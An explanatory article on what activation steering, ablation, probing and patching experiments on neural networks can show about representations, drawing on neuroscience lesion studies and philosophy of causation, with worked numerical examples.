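# What Changing a Neural Network's Activations Can and Cannot Show About Their Meaning

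## What is changed, what is measured and what is claimed

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, and nobody specifies what the network should compute at each step. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies what it does compute. In one of the field's most common experiments, a researcher finds a pattern inside the network that seems to stand for a concept, such as French text, refusal of a request, or a person's year of birth. The researcher alters the pattern while the network runs and observes the output. If the output changes in the expected way, the researcher concludes that the pattern represents the concept. How well the result supports that conclusion depends on what the researcher changed, measured and claimed.

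### Activations, layers and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then processes these lists, each computing new numbers from the previous layer's output. The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are its activations. Activations differ from input to input, while the network's weights stay fixed once training ends. A token's activations at a layer form a vector, h, which is a point in a space with one dimension for each number. In Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 numbers.

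Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and a layer adds to this vector instead of overwriting it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the step at layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each position separately. Apart from a rescaling step that the formula omits, the vector at layer 20 is the starting vector plus everything twenty layers have added. A vector that an experimenter adds enters the computation the same way.

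Individual numbers in h rarely line up with individual concepts. Nothing about the residual stream makes its individual coordinates special, so researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a vector v of length 1, and the product v·h (multiply matching entries, then sum) measures how far h extends along v. According to the linear representation hypothesis, many concepts correspond to directions, and v·h is the strength of the concept on the current input. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings; for some concepts, a curved surface or several interacting directions would be a better description.

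### Three edits and one measurement

An intervention changes h at one place during a run and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The simplest kind is addition:

h → h + αv

where α sets the strength. A vector that pushes behaviour in a chosen way is a steering vector, and a popular recipe for making one is to average the activations over prompts that produce the behaviour and subtract the average over prompts that do not.

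Ablation removes the component along v:

h → h − (v·h)v

After the edit, v·h is zero and the part of h at right angles to v is unchanged. The network may never produce a zero there on ordinary inputs, which would make the edit off-distribution, so some researchers use an average or the value from an unrelated input instead.

The third kind, activation patching, needs two runs. Take "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" as the base input and "The Colosseum is in the city of" as the source. The experimenter records the source activation and copies it into the base run, either whole or along one direction only:

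h(base) → h(base) + (v·h(source) − v·h(base))v

To check whether an edit has changed the model's answer from Paris to Rome, researchers usually measure logit(Paris) − logit(Rome). A logit is the score that the network's last step gives a possible next token. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. Raising all logits equally doesn't change it, and it shows small shifts long before the answer flips. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) uses logit(True) − logit(False) for a model that judges factual statements, and counts a flip when the sign changes. But the order of the two logits can reverse while the model's output turns to nonsense, so the study also checks that the model still answers "True" or "False".

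### Why probes were not enough

The older tool is the probe, a simple classifier that predicts a sentence's label from h. Researchers fit it to activations collected from many labelled sentences. If it does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about the labelled property, but the network may not use that information.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can find information that doesn't help a model with its task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense was no help. A probe still read tense from their simplest model with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a model trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. In a companion experiment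 where the same kind of model started with random vectors, the probe's accuracy was only about 60%.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased information that probes could read from BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from their context. A probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet after they projected out every direction from which a linear probe could read this, BERT predicted words about as well (94.2% accuracy, against 94.0% before). Erasing fine-grained parts of speech, which a probe read with 89.5% accuracy, cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much erasure reduced word-prediction accuracy. An unchanged score does not establish that the network does not use the information,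 because the network may hold a second copy or hold it in a form that linear erasure misses.

A probe can even land on a direction that does almost nothing. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trace this to the fitting procedure. Ordinary least squares gives each principal direction of the activations a weight equal to

(covariance with the property) ÷ (variance along the direction)

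so a direction along which h hardly varies can receive an enormous weight on the strength of a tiny covariance. In Llama-2-7B they fitted a probe for people's birth years, then patched one person's value along the probe's direction into another person's run. The squared error between the predicted decade and the source person's decade was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe with a penalty on large weights fitted the data less closely but brought the error down to 7.1. Testing on new names would have exposed the bad probe in Llama. In a small transformer with an artificial sequence task it would not: there the inert probe predicted unseen data about ten times better than the penalised one.

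### Almost any push changes the output

Interventions fix this problem but introduce another, because adding almost any vector to the activations changes the output. Take a site with only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and let the rest of the network compute w·h with w = (1, 3). The output is 2 + 3 = 5. Adding (1, 0) makes it 6. Adding (0, 1) makes it 8, and so does adding (0.6, 0.8). Only multiples of (3, −1) leave the output at 5, because they are orthogonal to w. Someone who picks a direction for a bad reason, or for no reason, will almost certainly change the output, and can make it rise or fall by choosing the sign of α.

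The arithmetic of an edit does not depend on what the numbers represent. Suppose the first number rises when the text is French in one network and rises with sentence length in another, and w is (1, 3) in both. Starting from the same h, any given addition or ablation has the same result in both networks. The networks differ in how ordinary inputs set the first number, and the edit overrides that.

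The direction of (3, −1), which lies in the null space of w, also illustrates the probe's failure. Activations could vary along it exactly as some property varies, and a probe could then predict the property without error, but this variation would not affect the output.

Real networks are not linear, but a small edit still changes the output by about α(g·v), where g is the gradient, the list of the output's sensitivities to each number in h. For a random direction in d dimensions, g·v is typically about 1/√d of its largest possible value, or 1/64 when d is 4,096. A random vector therefore usually has some small effect, and a larger α can make up much of the difference until the edit is too large for the approximation to hold. Since almost any direction will change the output, it is more informative to compare the effect with those of other directions of the same length, and to compare the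 change in the output that should have moved with the changes in outputs that should not have.

### Three claims behind one sentence

"This direction represents X" can mean at least three things.

The weakest claim is that the site affects the output. Any successful intervention shows this, but it doesn't establish what the site does. Mechanistic Validity's *Causal Evidence*, an online guide to methods, compares this to cutting a wire, which makes the signal disappear downstream even though the wire computed nothing.

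A claim with more content is that the direction carries information about X, meaning that v·h varies with X over ordinary inputs. Establishing this doesn't require an intervention. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age even if no system reads them. This claim also doesn't imply the weaker one, since the inert probe direction in Llama-2-7B carried information about birth years but had no measurable effect.

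The strongest claim is that the network uses the direction to represent X, meaning that later computation relies on v·h for information about X. For this to be true, v·h must carry information about X, changing v·h must affect the output, and that effect must match the effect of a real change in X. For example, if a direction represents that the text is French, increasing v·h on an English text should change spelling, punctuation and word choice in the ways that real French input does, not just make one French word more likely. Decreasing v·h on a French text should have the opposite effect.

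The philosopher Jacqueline Harding makes a similar distinction in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). Harding requires that a pattern of activations bear information about a property and that the system use that information to perform its task. The pattern must also be capable of misrepresenting the property, so that errors in the representation can explain errors in behaviour. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this last condition as unnecessary for deciding whether something is a representation. Both works still treat a system's use of information as more than a correlation between its activations and the property.

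Papers easily move from claims their evidence supports to claims it doesn't. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence by Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question (association, intervention and counterfactual), using a model's refusals as the example. If activations at a layer predict refusal, a researcher can conclude that refusal is readable there. If editing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can conclude that this edit changes refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round the model's refusals).

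### Necessity, sufficiency and two kinds of specificity

Four narrower properties make an intervention result more precise. Write M for the outcome measure, such as the logit difference.

A pattern is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails or weakens without it. Barez and colleagues score this as 1 − M(ablated)/M(intact), where M measures the behaviour. If ablation lowers the Paris-over-Rome difference from 4 to 1, the necessity score is 0.75.

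A pattern is sufficient if putting it in place produces the behaviour where it was absent. For patching, the score is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes: M(patched) − M(base), divided by M(source) − M(base). With a base of 4, a source of −4 and a patched value of −2, that is (−6)/(−8), again 0.75. Barez and colleagues also use a stricter test, keeping only the component and replacing everything outside it. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests necessity only on a particular distribution of inputs, and steering suggests sufficiency only in a particular context, because another component might compensate elsewhere.

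Specificity of effect means the edit changes the intended behaviour and leaves others alone. One score divides the size of the change in the intended behaviour by the total size of the changes in all the behaviours tested, including the intended one. Specificity of direction means the chosen direction, v, has the effect and other directions of equal size do not. A comparable score divides the effect of v by the sum of that effect and the average effect of control directions. On this second score, 0.5 means no specificity. The same is true of the first score when only one other behaviour is tested.

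Four invented rules show that some of these properties can hold without the others. In each, the numbers z1, z2, z3 and so on are all 1 when the behaviour is present and all 0 when it is absent. The experimenter edits only z1 and uses the other numbers at the site as controls. N is a second behaviour that the edit should not change.

| Rule for M | Effect on N | Necessity | Sufficiency | Specificity of effect | Specificity of direction |
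|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 × z2 × z3 | same rule | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| largest of z1, z2, z3 | same rule | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| average of z1 to z100 | none | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.95u + 0.05z1, where u bypasses the site | same rule | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the product, every number is necessary for the behaviour, none is sufficient, and all matter equally. In the maximum, any one number can produce the behaviour, so none is necessary. In the average, z1 affects only M, but it contributes only a hundredth of the result, as does each of the other ninety-nine numbers. Under the last rule, z1 is the only number at the site that affects M, but its effect is small and it changes N just as much.

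Results from trained networks are less clear-cut. Strict necessity and sufficiency are hard to achieve together, as Barez and colleagues note, and redundancy like that of the second rule is one reason. It is also hard to make an effect specific, because removing one property tends to damage related ones. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by giving BERT the erased labels as extra inputs and retraining its output step. Word prediction recovered to 92.7% for fine-grained parts of speech, but only to 73.8% for grammatical dependency labels (subject, object and the like), so erasing the dependency labels had also removed other information.

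Showing that an effect is specific to the chosen directions requires comparing it with the effect of changing random ones. This control is easy to run and can overturn a result. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes it in the scores for an image classifier: switching off eight filters selected for a class reduced recognition of that class by 34.7 percentage points more than switching off eight random filters. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) applied the control to the erasure of dependency labels from BERT. The original erasure method, which took 779 projections in a space of 768 dimensions, reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 8.7%, but the same number of random projections reduced it to 4.7%. The evidence about dependency labels comes instead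 from a cleaner method that removes only 41 directions, which reduced accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% when 41 random directions were removed.

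## Lessons from brain lesions and from the philosophy of causation

Neuroscientists were removing, silencing and stimulating parts of brains long before anyone edited a neural network, and they drew the same kind of conclusion from the results. They reasoned that if an animal can no longer do something after losing a brain area, the area must be involved in doing it, but "involved" is vague.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

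In a brain, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so it is hard to tell a good inference from a bad one. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by running standard neuroscience experiments on a machine that engineers understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, which made an accurate simulation possible. Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours.

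A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by keeping it switched on, then started each game and recorded a loss of function if the chip never drew the first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| none | 1,565 |
| one | 186 |
| two | 200 |
| all three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

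By the usual standard, each of the 186 transistors in the second row is necessary for one game and irrelevant to the other two, so a researcher might conclude that some of them are Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call such a finding "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to circuits such as adders, which sum binary numbers for whatever program is running. Suppose that a fault in an adder matters only when an addition carries a 1 into a certain column, and that only Donkey Kong performs such an addition before its first frame. In a test that ends at the first frame, the fault would then stop only Donkey Kong. Space Invaders might also fail in a longer test, and a fourth game might fail immediately.

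The effect was real and, on the three games tested, perfectly specific, but the label was wrong. The experimenters measured games, and no part of the chip is for a particular game. A direction in a language model that changes refusals and leaves two other measured behaviours alone could be mislabelled in the same way. Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if they could have controlled which instructions the chip was executing, for instance by making it repeat one arithmetic operation, or if they had known to look for adders.

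Recording without intervening worked no better. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but the five that Jonas and Kording illustrate play no direct role in setting that brightness.

### A skill that survives a lesion but not a drug

Unlike processors, brains adapt to damage, and this exposed a different error. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Their laboratory had already found that rats keep this skill after permanently losing their motor cortex, at least when tested five to ten days later. But when the team used the drug muscimol to silence a much smaller part of the motor cortex in five trained rats, performance collapsed. One rat underwent both procedures, and its lever-pressing collapsed under the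 drug but was unaffected by the later lesion. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the discrepancy was discovered by chance, after Bence Ölveczky, one of the researchers, accidentally damaged a rat's motor cortex while injecting the drug and decided to destroy the area completely for comparison.

If the motor cortex supplied the instructions for the movement, removing it permanently should do at least as much harm as silencing it temporarily. To find out why it did not, the team turned to zebra finches, whose song circuits are better mapped. A small area called Nif sends excitatory signals to another area, HVC, which neuroscientists believe generates the timing of the song. Birds that had lost Nif sang normally when they resumed singing two days later. Birds whose Nif was temporarily silenced with muscimol typically sang within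 20 minutes, but their song resembled the unstructured babble of young birds. Practice cannot explain the difference, because neither the lesioned rats nor the lesioned birds had practised in the meantime.

The team then destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. Activity in HVC dropped at once and recovered over the following hours. The song returned to its old form by the second day, and the pattern of HVC activity that accompanied it returned by the third. HVC can evidently produce the song without Nif, but not in the first hours after losing its usual input.

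Otchy and colleagues call a circuit permissive if a behaviour needs the circuit's activity while it is happening but gets no essential information from it. An instructive circuit contributes information or computation that the rest of the system cannot get elsewhere. Motor cortex looks permissive for lever-pressing, as does Nif for song. A permissive input may also seem more or less important depending on how the experimenter disturbs it. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, stimulating Nif's terminals in HVC with 200-millisecond pulses of light left the song unchanged in four birds, although stimulating the same terminals with light altered HVC's firing in anaesthetised birds.

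The same distinction applies to artificial networks, as a simple example shows. Suppose a unit fires when z + u exceeds 6. On every ordinary input z is 5, while u is 3 for French text and 0 for English, so the unit fires only for French. If an experimenter sets z to 0, the unit never fires. If she sets z to 7, it fires for everything. She would conclude that z is both necessary and sufficient for the French response, yet z carries no information about language because it is the same on every input. Replacing z with its average, 5, reveals the mistake, because the unit's responses don't change. Neuroscientists have a related aim with what *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* calls "within-manifold" perturbations, which alter activity only in ways consistent with the circuit's natural activity.

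A network with fixed weights doesn't recalibrate as HVC did in the days after the lesion, so ablating one of its activations is more like injecting the drug than making the lesion.

Even in animals, recovery is ambiguous. Some researchers have treated it as the hallmark of a permissive area, as *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* reports, but another area might have taken over an instructive area's job. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, devised a three-stage test to separate the two possibilities. They trained mice to detect faint visual patterns and used light to silence the primary visual cortex, V1:

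- Silencing V1 on a third of trials badly impaired detection.
- They then silenced V1 for entire sessions over six days. By the first full day the mice had largely recovered, although in separate recordings this kind of illumination cut V1's firing by about three quarters.
- When they went back to silencing a third of trials, the deficit returned.

If a downstream area had adjusted to doing without V1, as HVC did without Nif, brief silencing should no longer have mattered in the last stage. The full sessions also didn't start badly, as they should have if the adjustment had worn off between sessions while V1 was working normally. Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice normally rely on V1 for this task and can switch to other areas when they have to. The test doesn't show what information V1 supplies.

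### The quarrel over "necessary and sufficient"

Biologists often call a gene or a group of neurons "necessary and sufficient" for a behaviour when removing it stops the behaviour and activating it produces the behaviour. In *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018) argue that this misapplies a phrase from formal logic. In logic, having four equal sides and four equal angles is necessary and sufficient for a polygon to be a square, which means that the two descriptions apply to exactly the same figures. An experiment that removes neurons and another that activates them do not establish that kind of equivalence. Yoshihara and Yoshihara prefer the phrase "indispensable and inducing" or, better still, an explanation of each experiment's limits.

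Very little meets the strict standard. The blog post *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons* (Neurocritic, 2018) relays a count of "command neurons", cells whose activity triggers a whole behaviour. Only three qualify, one each in a lobster, a sea slug and a fruit fly.

Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, defend the phrase. They say geneticists use it as shorthand for the results of two experiments and never meant it as a definition. A gene can pass one test and fail the other, and so can a brain area. *Methods matter* gives the example of the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, which both control eye movements. Stimulating either area makes the eyes move, so each is sufficient. Destroying both causes a lasting deficit, but destroying only one causes a deficit that soon passes, so neither is necessary for long.

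Anderson and Sternberg concede that the results of manipulating a whole population of neurons can be ambiguous, because some neurons may account for the effect of removal and others for the effect of activation. Different parts of a network's layer, or of a subspace of its activations, can likewise account for the two effects.

They also make a good case for intervening. Researchers on daily rhythms spent years studying genes and proteins that oscillated with the body's clock but turned out to be only readouts of it. They then used genetic experiments to find the core clock genes. A probe can mislead researchers in the same way, and an intervention is the natural way to catch the mistake.

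The objection that survives this defence is that a circuit's effect depends on context. In *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, Gomez-Marin points out that activating a circuit is enough for the experimenter to produce a behaviour only because everything else needed is already in place. *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited*, an essay by Grace Lindsay in The Transmitter, gives the example of a brainstem area that researchers described as sufficient for a mouse's cries, although the mouse also needs lungs and vocal cords. Chemical signals in the brain can also drastically change how downstream circuits respond, and experimenters rarely know what state those circuits are in, so a slightly different set-up can give the opposite result. Gomez-Marin also argues that intervening is not explaining, since one can learn to turn a behaviour on and off without learning how the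 animal produces it.

All of this is consistent with the claim that the circuit affects the behaviour under the conditions tested, but that is not enough to conclude that the circuit is what produces the behaviour. Researchers who study artificial networks can investigate this more easily, because they can record every activation and rerun the same edit under many different prompts, but they still have to run these checks.

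### Clumsy interventions, switches and dials

The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation makes some of these complaints precise. On this theory, X causes Y if, in some background conditions, an intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must set X directly, overriding whatever normally determines it, must affect Y only through X, and must not coincide with another cause of Y. For example, a barometer's needle falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause a storm. Lowering the air pressure over the whole region would move the needle and might well cause a storm, but it wouldn't count as an intervention on the needle, because its effect on the weather wouldn't go through the needle.

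Philosophers call a manipulation "fat-handed" if it changes several things at once, and careful biologists test for this. Muscimol might have spread from Nif into HVC, so Otchy and colleagues injected the same dose outside Nif and closer to HVC, and the song was unaffected. Quintana and colleagues shone their light on mice that lacked the light-sensitive protein, and performance stayed the same. With the drug's spread ruled out, silencing Nif does cause the song to degrade, by Woodward's standard. The harm runs through HVC, but the standard allows this because HVC lies on the path from Nif to the song. A genuine cause by this standard can still have only a permissive role.

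Software can change one activation and nothing else at that point in the run, which makes it more selective than any drug. Whether the edit is fat-handed depends on the variable named in the claim. Suppose v and f are unit vectors, where v is the proposed direction for French, f tracks how formal the text is, and v·f = 0.6. Adding 5v raises the component along v by 5 and the component along f by 3. This is a clean intervention on the activation vector, but a fat-handed one on whether the text is French, because it also changes formality, which may be why the output changed.

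Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, also describes ways in which causal relations that pass the basic test can differ. One is stability, meaning whether the relation survives changes in background conditions. Lindsay finds stability missing from claims of sufficiency. A second difference is specificity, which here means fine-grained control, not the specificity of effect or of direction defined earlier. A radio's power switch and its tuning dial both affect what comes out of the loudspeaker, but the dial gives finer control because it selects among many stations, while the switch only turns the sound on or off.

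One way to measure this is to set the cause to each of its values equally often and calculate how much information its setting gives about the effect. A switch with two positions gives at most 1 bit, while a dial that selects among 16 stations gives log₂16 = 4 bits. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, uses formal measures of causation to explore Woodward's suggestion that specificity can clarify the distinction between permissive and instructive causes. In Calcott's example, the presence of a protein triggers the formation of an entire body part, but the instructions for building it come from elsewhere.

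Anderson and Sternberg distinguish permissive from instructive causes differently. Petrol is permissive because a car needs it to run but goes no faster on a full tank than on half a tank, whereas the accelerator is instructive because pressing it harder makes the car go faster. This test is easier to run than Otchy and colleagues' but doesn't always give the same result. Raising z from 5 to 7 in the example above makes the unit fire more often, so z counts as instructive on this test even though it carries no information about the text.

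An outcome with only two values can reveal at most 1 bit, so an experimenter who records only whether a game starts, or whether a model refuses, can't tell a dial from a switch. Measuring the output more finely helps, but it still doesn't show that an activation stands for anything. In the earlier example with two numbers, adding α(0, 1) gives an output of 5 + 3α, so the control is as fine-grained as possible even if the second number stands for nothing.

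An intervention must also produce the answer that matches the value it sets. If a certain value along a direction goes with people born in the 1920s on ordinary inputs, setting that value should make the model answer "1920s", and setting the value that goes with the 1950s should make it answer "1950s". The birth-year experiment in Llama-2-7B compared answers in this way. *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity* lists some encouraging cases from neuroscience. Altering the responses of neurons selective for the direction of motion changes the direction an animal perceives, and altering those of face-selective neurons biases it towards classifying objects as faces. A merely permissive role would not explain why the effect matches what the neurons respond to.

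### What makes a pattern a representation

Philosophers who ask when a system represents something set similar requirements. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) matches each of Harding's three criteria (information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation) to an experiment. A probe that predicts the property is evidence of information. If an edit that reduces the information makes the model worse at its task, that is evidence of use. To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter finds cases where the probe's reading is wrong, shifts the activations until the reading is right, and checks whether the model's performance improves.

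Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is", and a probe reads the subject as singular. If changing the activations so that the probe reads plural makes the model write "are", then a mistaken representation of the subject explains the mistaken verb. *Language Models as Models of Language* describes an intervention on number information that improved a model's accuracy at subject-verb agreement.

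The third criterion is the disputed one. *Representation in large language models* rejects it, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the criterion redundant for its own purposes, since the paper already requires that a model's beliefs be accurate and that the model use them. To test for use, it proposes pushing an activation towards "false" and checking whether the model's answers get worse as its belief becomes less accurate.

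An edit that corrects a model's error is better evidence of what the edited activations mean than an edit that makes the model worse. There are many ways to make a model worse at grammar, most of them unrelated to grammar, but few edits will repair a particular mistake.

Showing that a change to an activation changes the output doesn't establish any of Harding's three conditions. It doesn't test for information, as the constant z showed, or for misrepresentation, because nobody has compared the activation with the truth. It is only partial evidence of use, because it shows that later computation depends on the activation, while the criterion requires that computation to depend on the information the activation carries.

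Adding a successful probe does not close this gap. If z is 5.1 for French text and 4.9 for English, and the rest of the example is unchanged, a probe can read the language from z without error. Setting z to 0 still eliminates the French response, so z seems to pass the tests for both information and use. But swapping the two values of z does not change when the unit fires. French text with a z of 4.9 gives a sum of 7.9, so the unit still fires, and English text with a z of 5.1 gives a sum of 5.1, so it still does not. The French response depends on z being somewhere near 5, but the unit's information about the language comes entirely from u.

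## Removing and restoring activity: tests of necessity and sufficiency

In the last example, setting z to zero eliminated the French response, but swapping its French and English values changed nothing. Language models contain activations like z, so the result of a necessity test can depend on how the experimenter removes the activation.

### Three ways to remove an activation

Write a component's activation on prompt x as

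a(x) = ā + d(x)

where ā is the average over many prompts and d(x) is the deviation on this one. Zero ablation sets a(x) to 0, which removes both terms. Mean ablation sets it to ā, which removes only d(x). Resample ablation copies in the value from another prompt, ā + d(x′), so the deviation has an ordinary size but belongs to the wrong input. Any information about the prompt must be in d(x), because ā is the same for every prompt. If zeroing does damage and the other two methods don't, the network probably depends on the constant.

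Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Yavuz chose twelve neurons (single numbers inside the MLPs) based on the measured or estimated effect of zeroing them. Zeroing all twelve cut the margin between the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons barely changed it. Zeroing the same twelve cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions. But the margin hardly moved when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with their averages or with their values from a different capital question, even if that question had a different correct letter. The values typically differed from their averages by only 0.12, compared with a typical size of about 2.5. The answer depended on these neurons, but there is no sign that they carried information about particular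 capitals.

The comparison with random neurons could not have revealed this. That comparison, like the random projections in the amnesic-probing experiments on BERT, guards against mistaking general damage for the loss of a property. But random neurons can differ from the chosen ones both in the information they carry and in how much the network depends on them. Resampling avoids this problem because it keeps the same neurons and changes only the information they carry.

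*Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) uses a more demanding comparison, the double dissociation, from neuropsychology. An archetype here is an abstract pattern, such as a tipping point, found in texts on many topics. When the experimenters zeroed the neurons they had assigned to tipping points, the model no longer recognised the pattern but still recognised the text's field. Zeroing the field's neurons had the opposite effect. Each set held 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4% of the total, and zeroing as many random neurons, or another archetype's, didn't change the model's answers. General damage can't explain why each removal impaired a different ability. But zeroing also removes any constant input a set supplies, and one kind of answer might depend on that constant while the other doesn't.

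Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the three methods on one scale. They used pairs of statements that differ only in the fact asserted, so that one is true and the other false. If a neuron has the value a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, then setting it to v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, and averages 3.4 over the whole dataset. On the true statement, the unedited neuron has λ = 1. At λ = 0 its activation is 3, midway between the two values, so it no longer distinguishes the statements. At λ = −1 it is 2, its value on the false statement. Mean ablation gives λ = 0.4, which weakens the signal for "true" but leaves some of it in place. Zero ablation gives λ = −3, which pushes the neuron strongly towards "false", as far beyond the false value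 as that value is from the true one. An experimenter may describe both edits as removal despite these different effects.

### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

Resampling is more informative when the two prompts differ in only one respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Copying in activations from "The Louvre is in" helps show where the model handles the landmark, while copying them from the Italian version of the sentence helps show where it handles the language. Zeroing a component would disrupt everything it contributes, so the experimenter couldn't tell which contribution mattered.

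The copying can go in either direction between a run on the "clean" prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a run on the "corrupted" prompt, which is an altered version of it. Noising copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean one to find out which of the clean activations are necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted one to find out which are sufficient to restore it. The two procedures often find different components.

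Suppose two components, A and B, feed a third, C, which determines the output. A and B are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run.

| How C combines A and B | Clean run | Clean run with A corrupted | Corrupted run | Corrupted run with A restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR (either suffices) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND (C needs both) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the OR circuit, corrupting A alone has no effect because B is enough to produce the behaviour, so an experimenter who only corrupts single components will miss both. If both are corrupted, restoring A alone fully restores the behaviour. In the AND circuit, corrupting A alone destroys the behaviour, but if both are corrupted, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted. Experimenters who only restore single components will therefore miss both A and B in this circuit. Patching A and B together avoids the problem,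 but the experimenter first has to suspect that they work together.

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, makes this mistake. It states that if restoring an activation leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was elsewhere. This is false in the AND circuit, where A holds half of what C needs.

A successful restoration can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head (one of the units in a layer that move information between tokens) copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising one component at a time finds only the neuron, because its clean value already reflects the earlier steps. Copying the final layer's whole residual stream at the last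 token from the clean run will always restore the answer, because the model computes its next token from that vector alone. Sufficiency at a late site is therefore very little evidence of where or how the model worked out the answer.

Patching also can't detect anything the two prompts share. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it can find components that distinguish the two people, but not components that respond to political leaders in general or that make the answer a country. Zero ablation might find those components, though it wouldn't identify their function. Yavuz's twelve neurons may likewise contribute something that every capital question requires.

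### How the corruption and the metric change the result

Researchers can corrupt a prompt by replacing a word with a similar one, or by adding random noise to the vectors of the important words. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). Meng and colleagues had earlier used noise, and their results suggested that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-to-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the test on 145 pairs of prompts. The effect of restoring MLP activations had a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but the peak was between a fifth and a half as high when they replaced words.

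Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise pushes the model off-distribution, and tested this on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". In GPT-2 small, heads known as name movers copy the answer to the output. On clean sentences, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the heads' attention moved to "John". With noise, their attention was split between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring a group of earlier heads that guide the name movers recovered the whole logit difference after a replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Noise had evidently disturbed more than the information it was meant to remove. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words where possible, although noise doesn't always give the sharper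 peak. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, replacement did.

The results also depend on which word is corrupted. Corrupting the second "John" missed most of the name movers, while corrupting the first two names revealed all three with almost every method.

Meng and colleagues had also restored several neighbouring layers at a time. Zhang and Nanda found that, for windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect peaked at 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. One possible reason is that the layers jointly do something that none of them can do alone. In that case, the joint result is evidence about the whole window rather than the layer at its centre.

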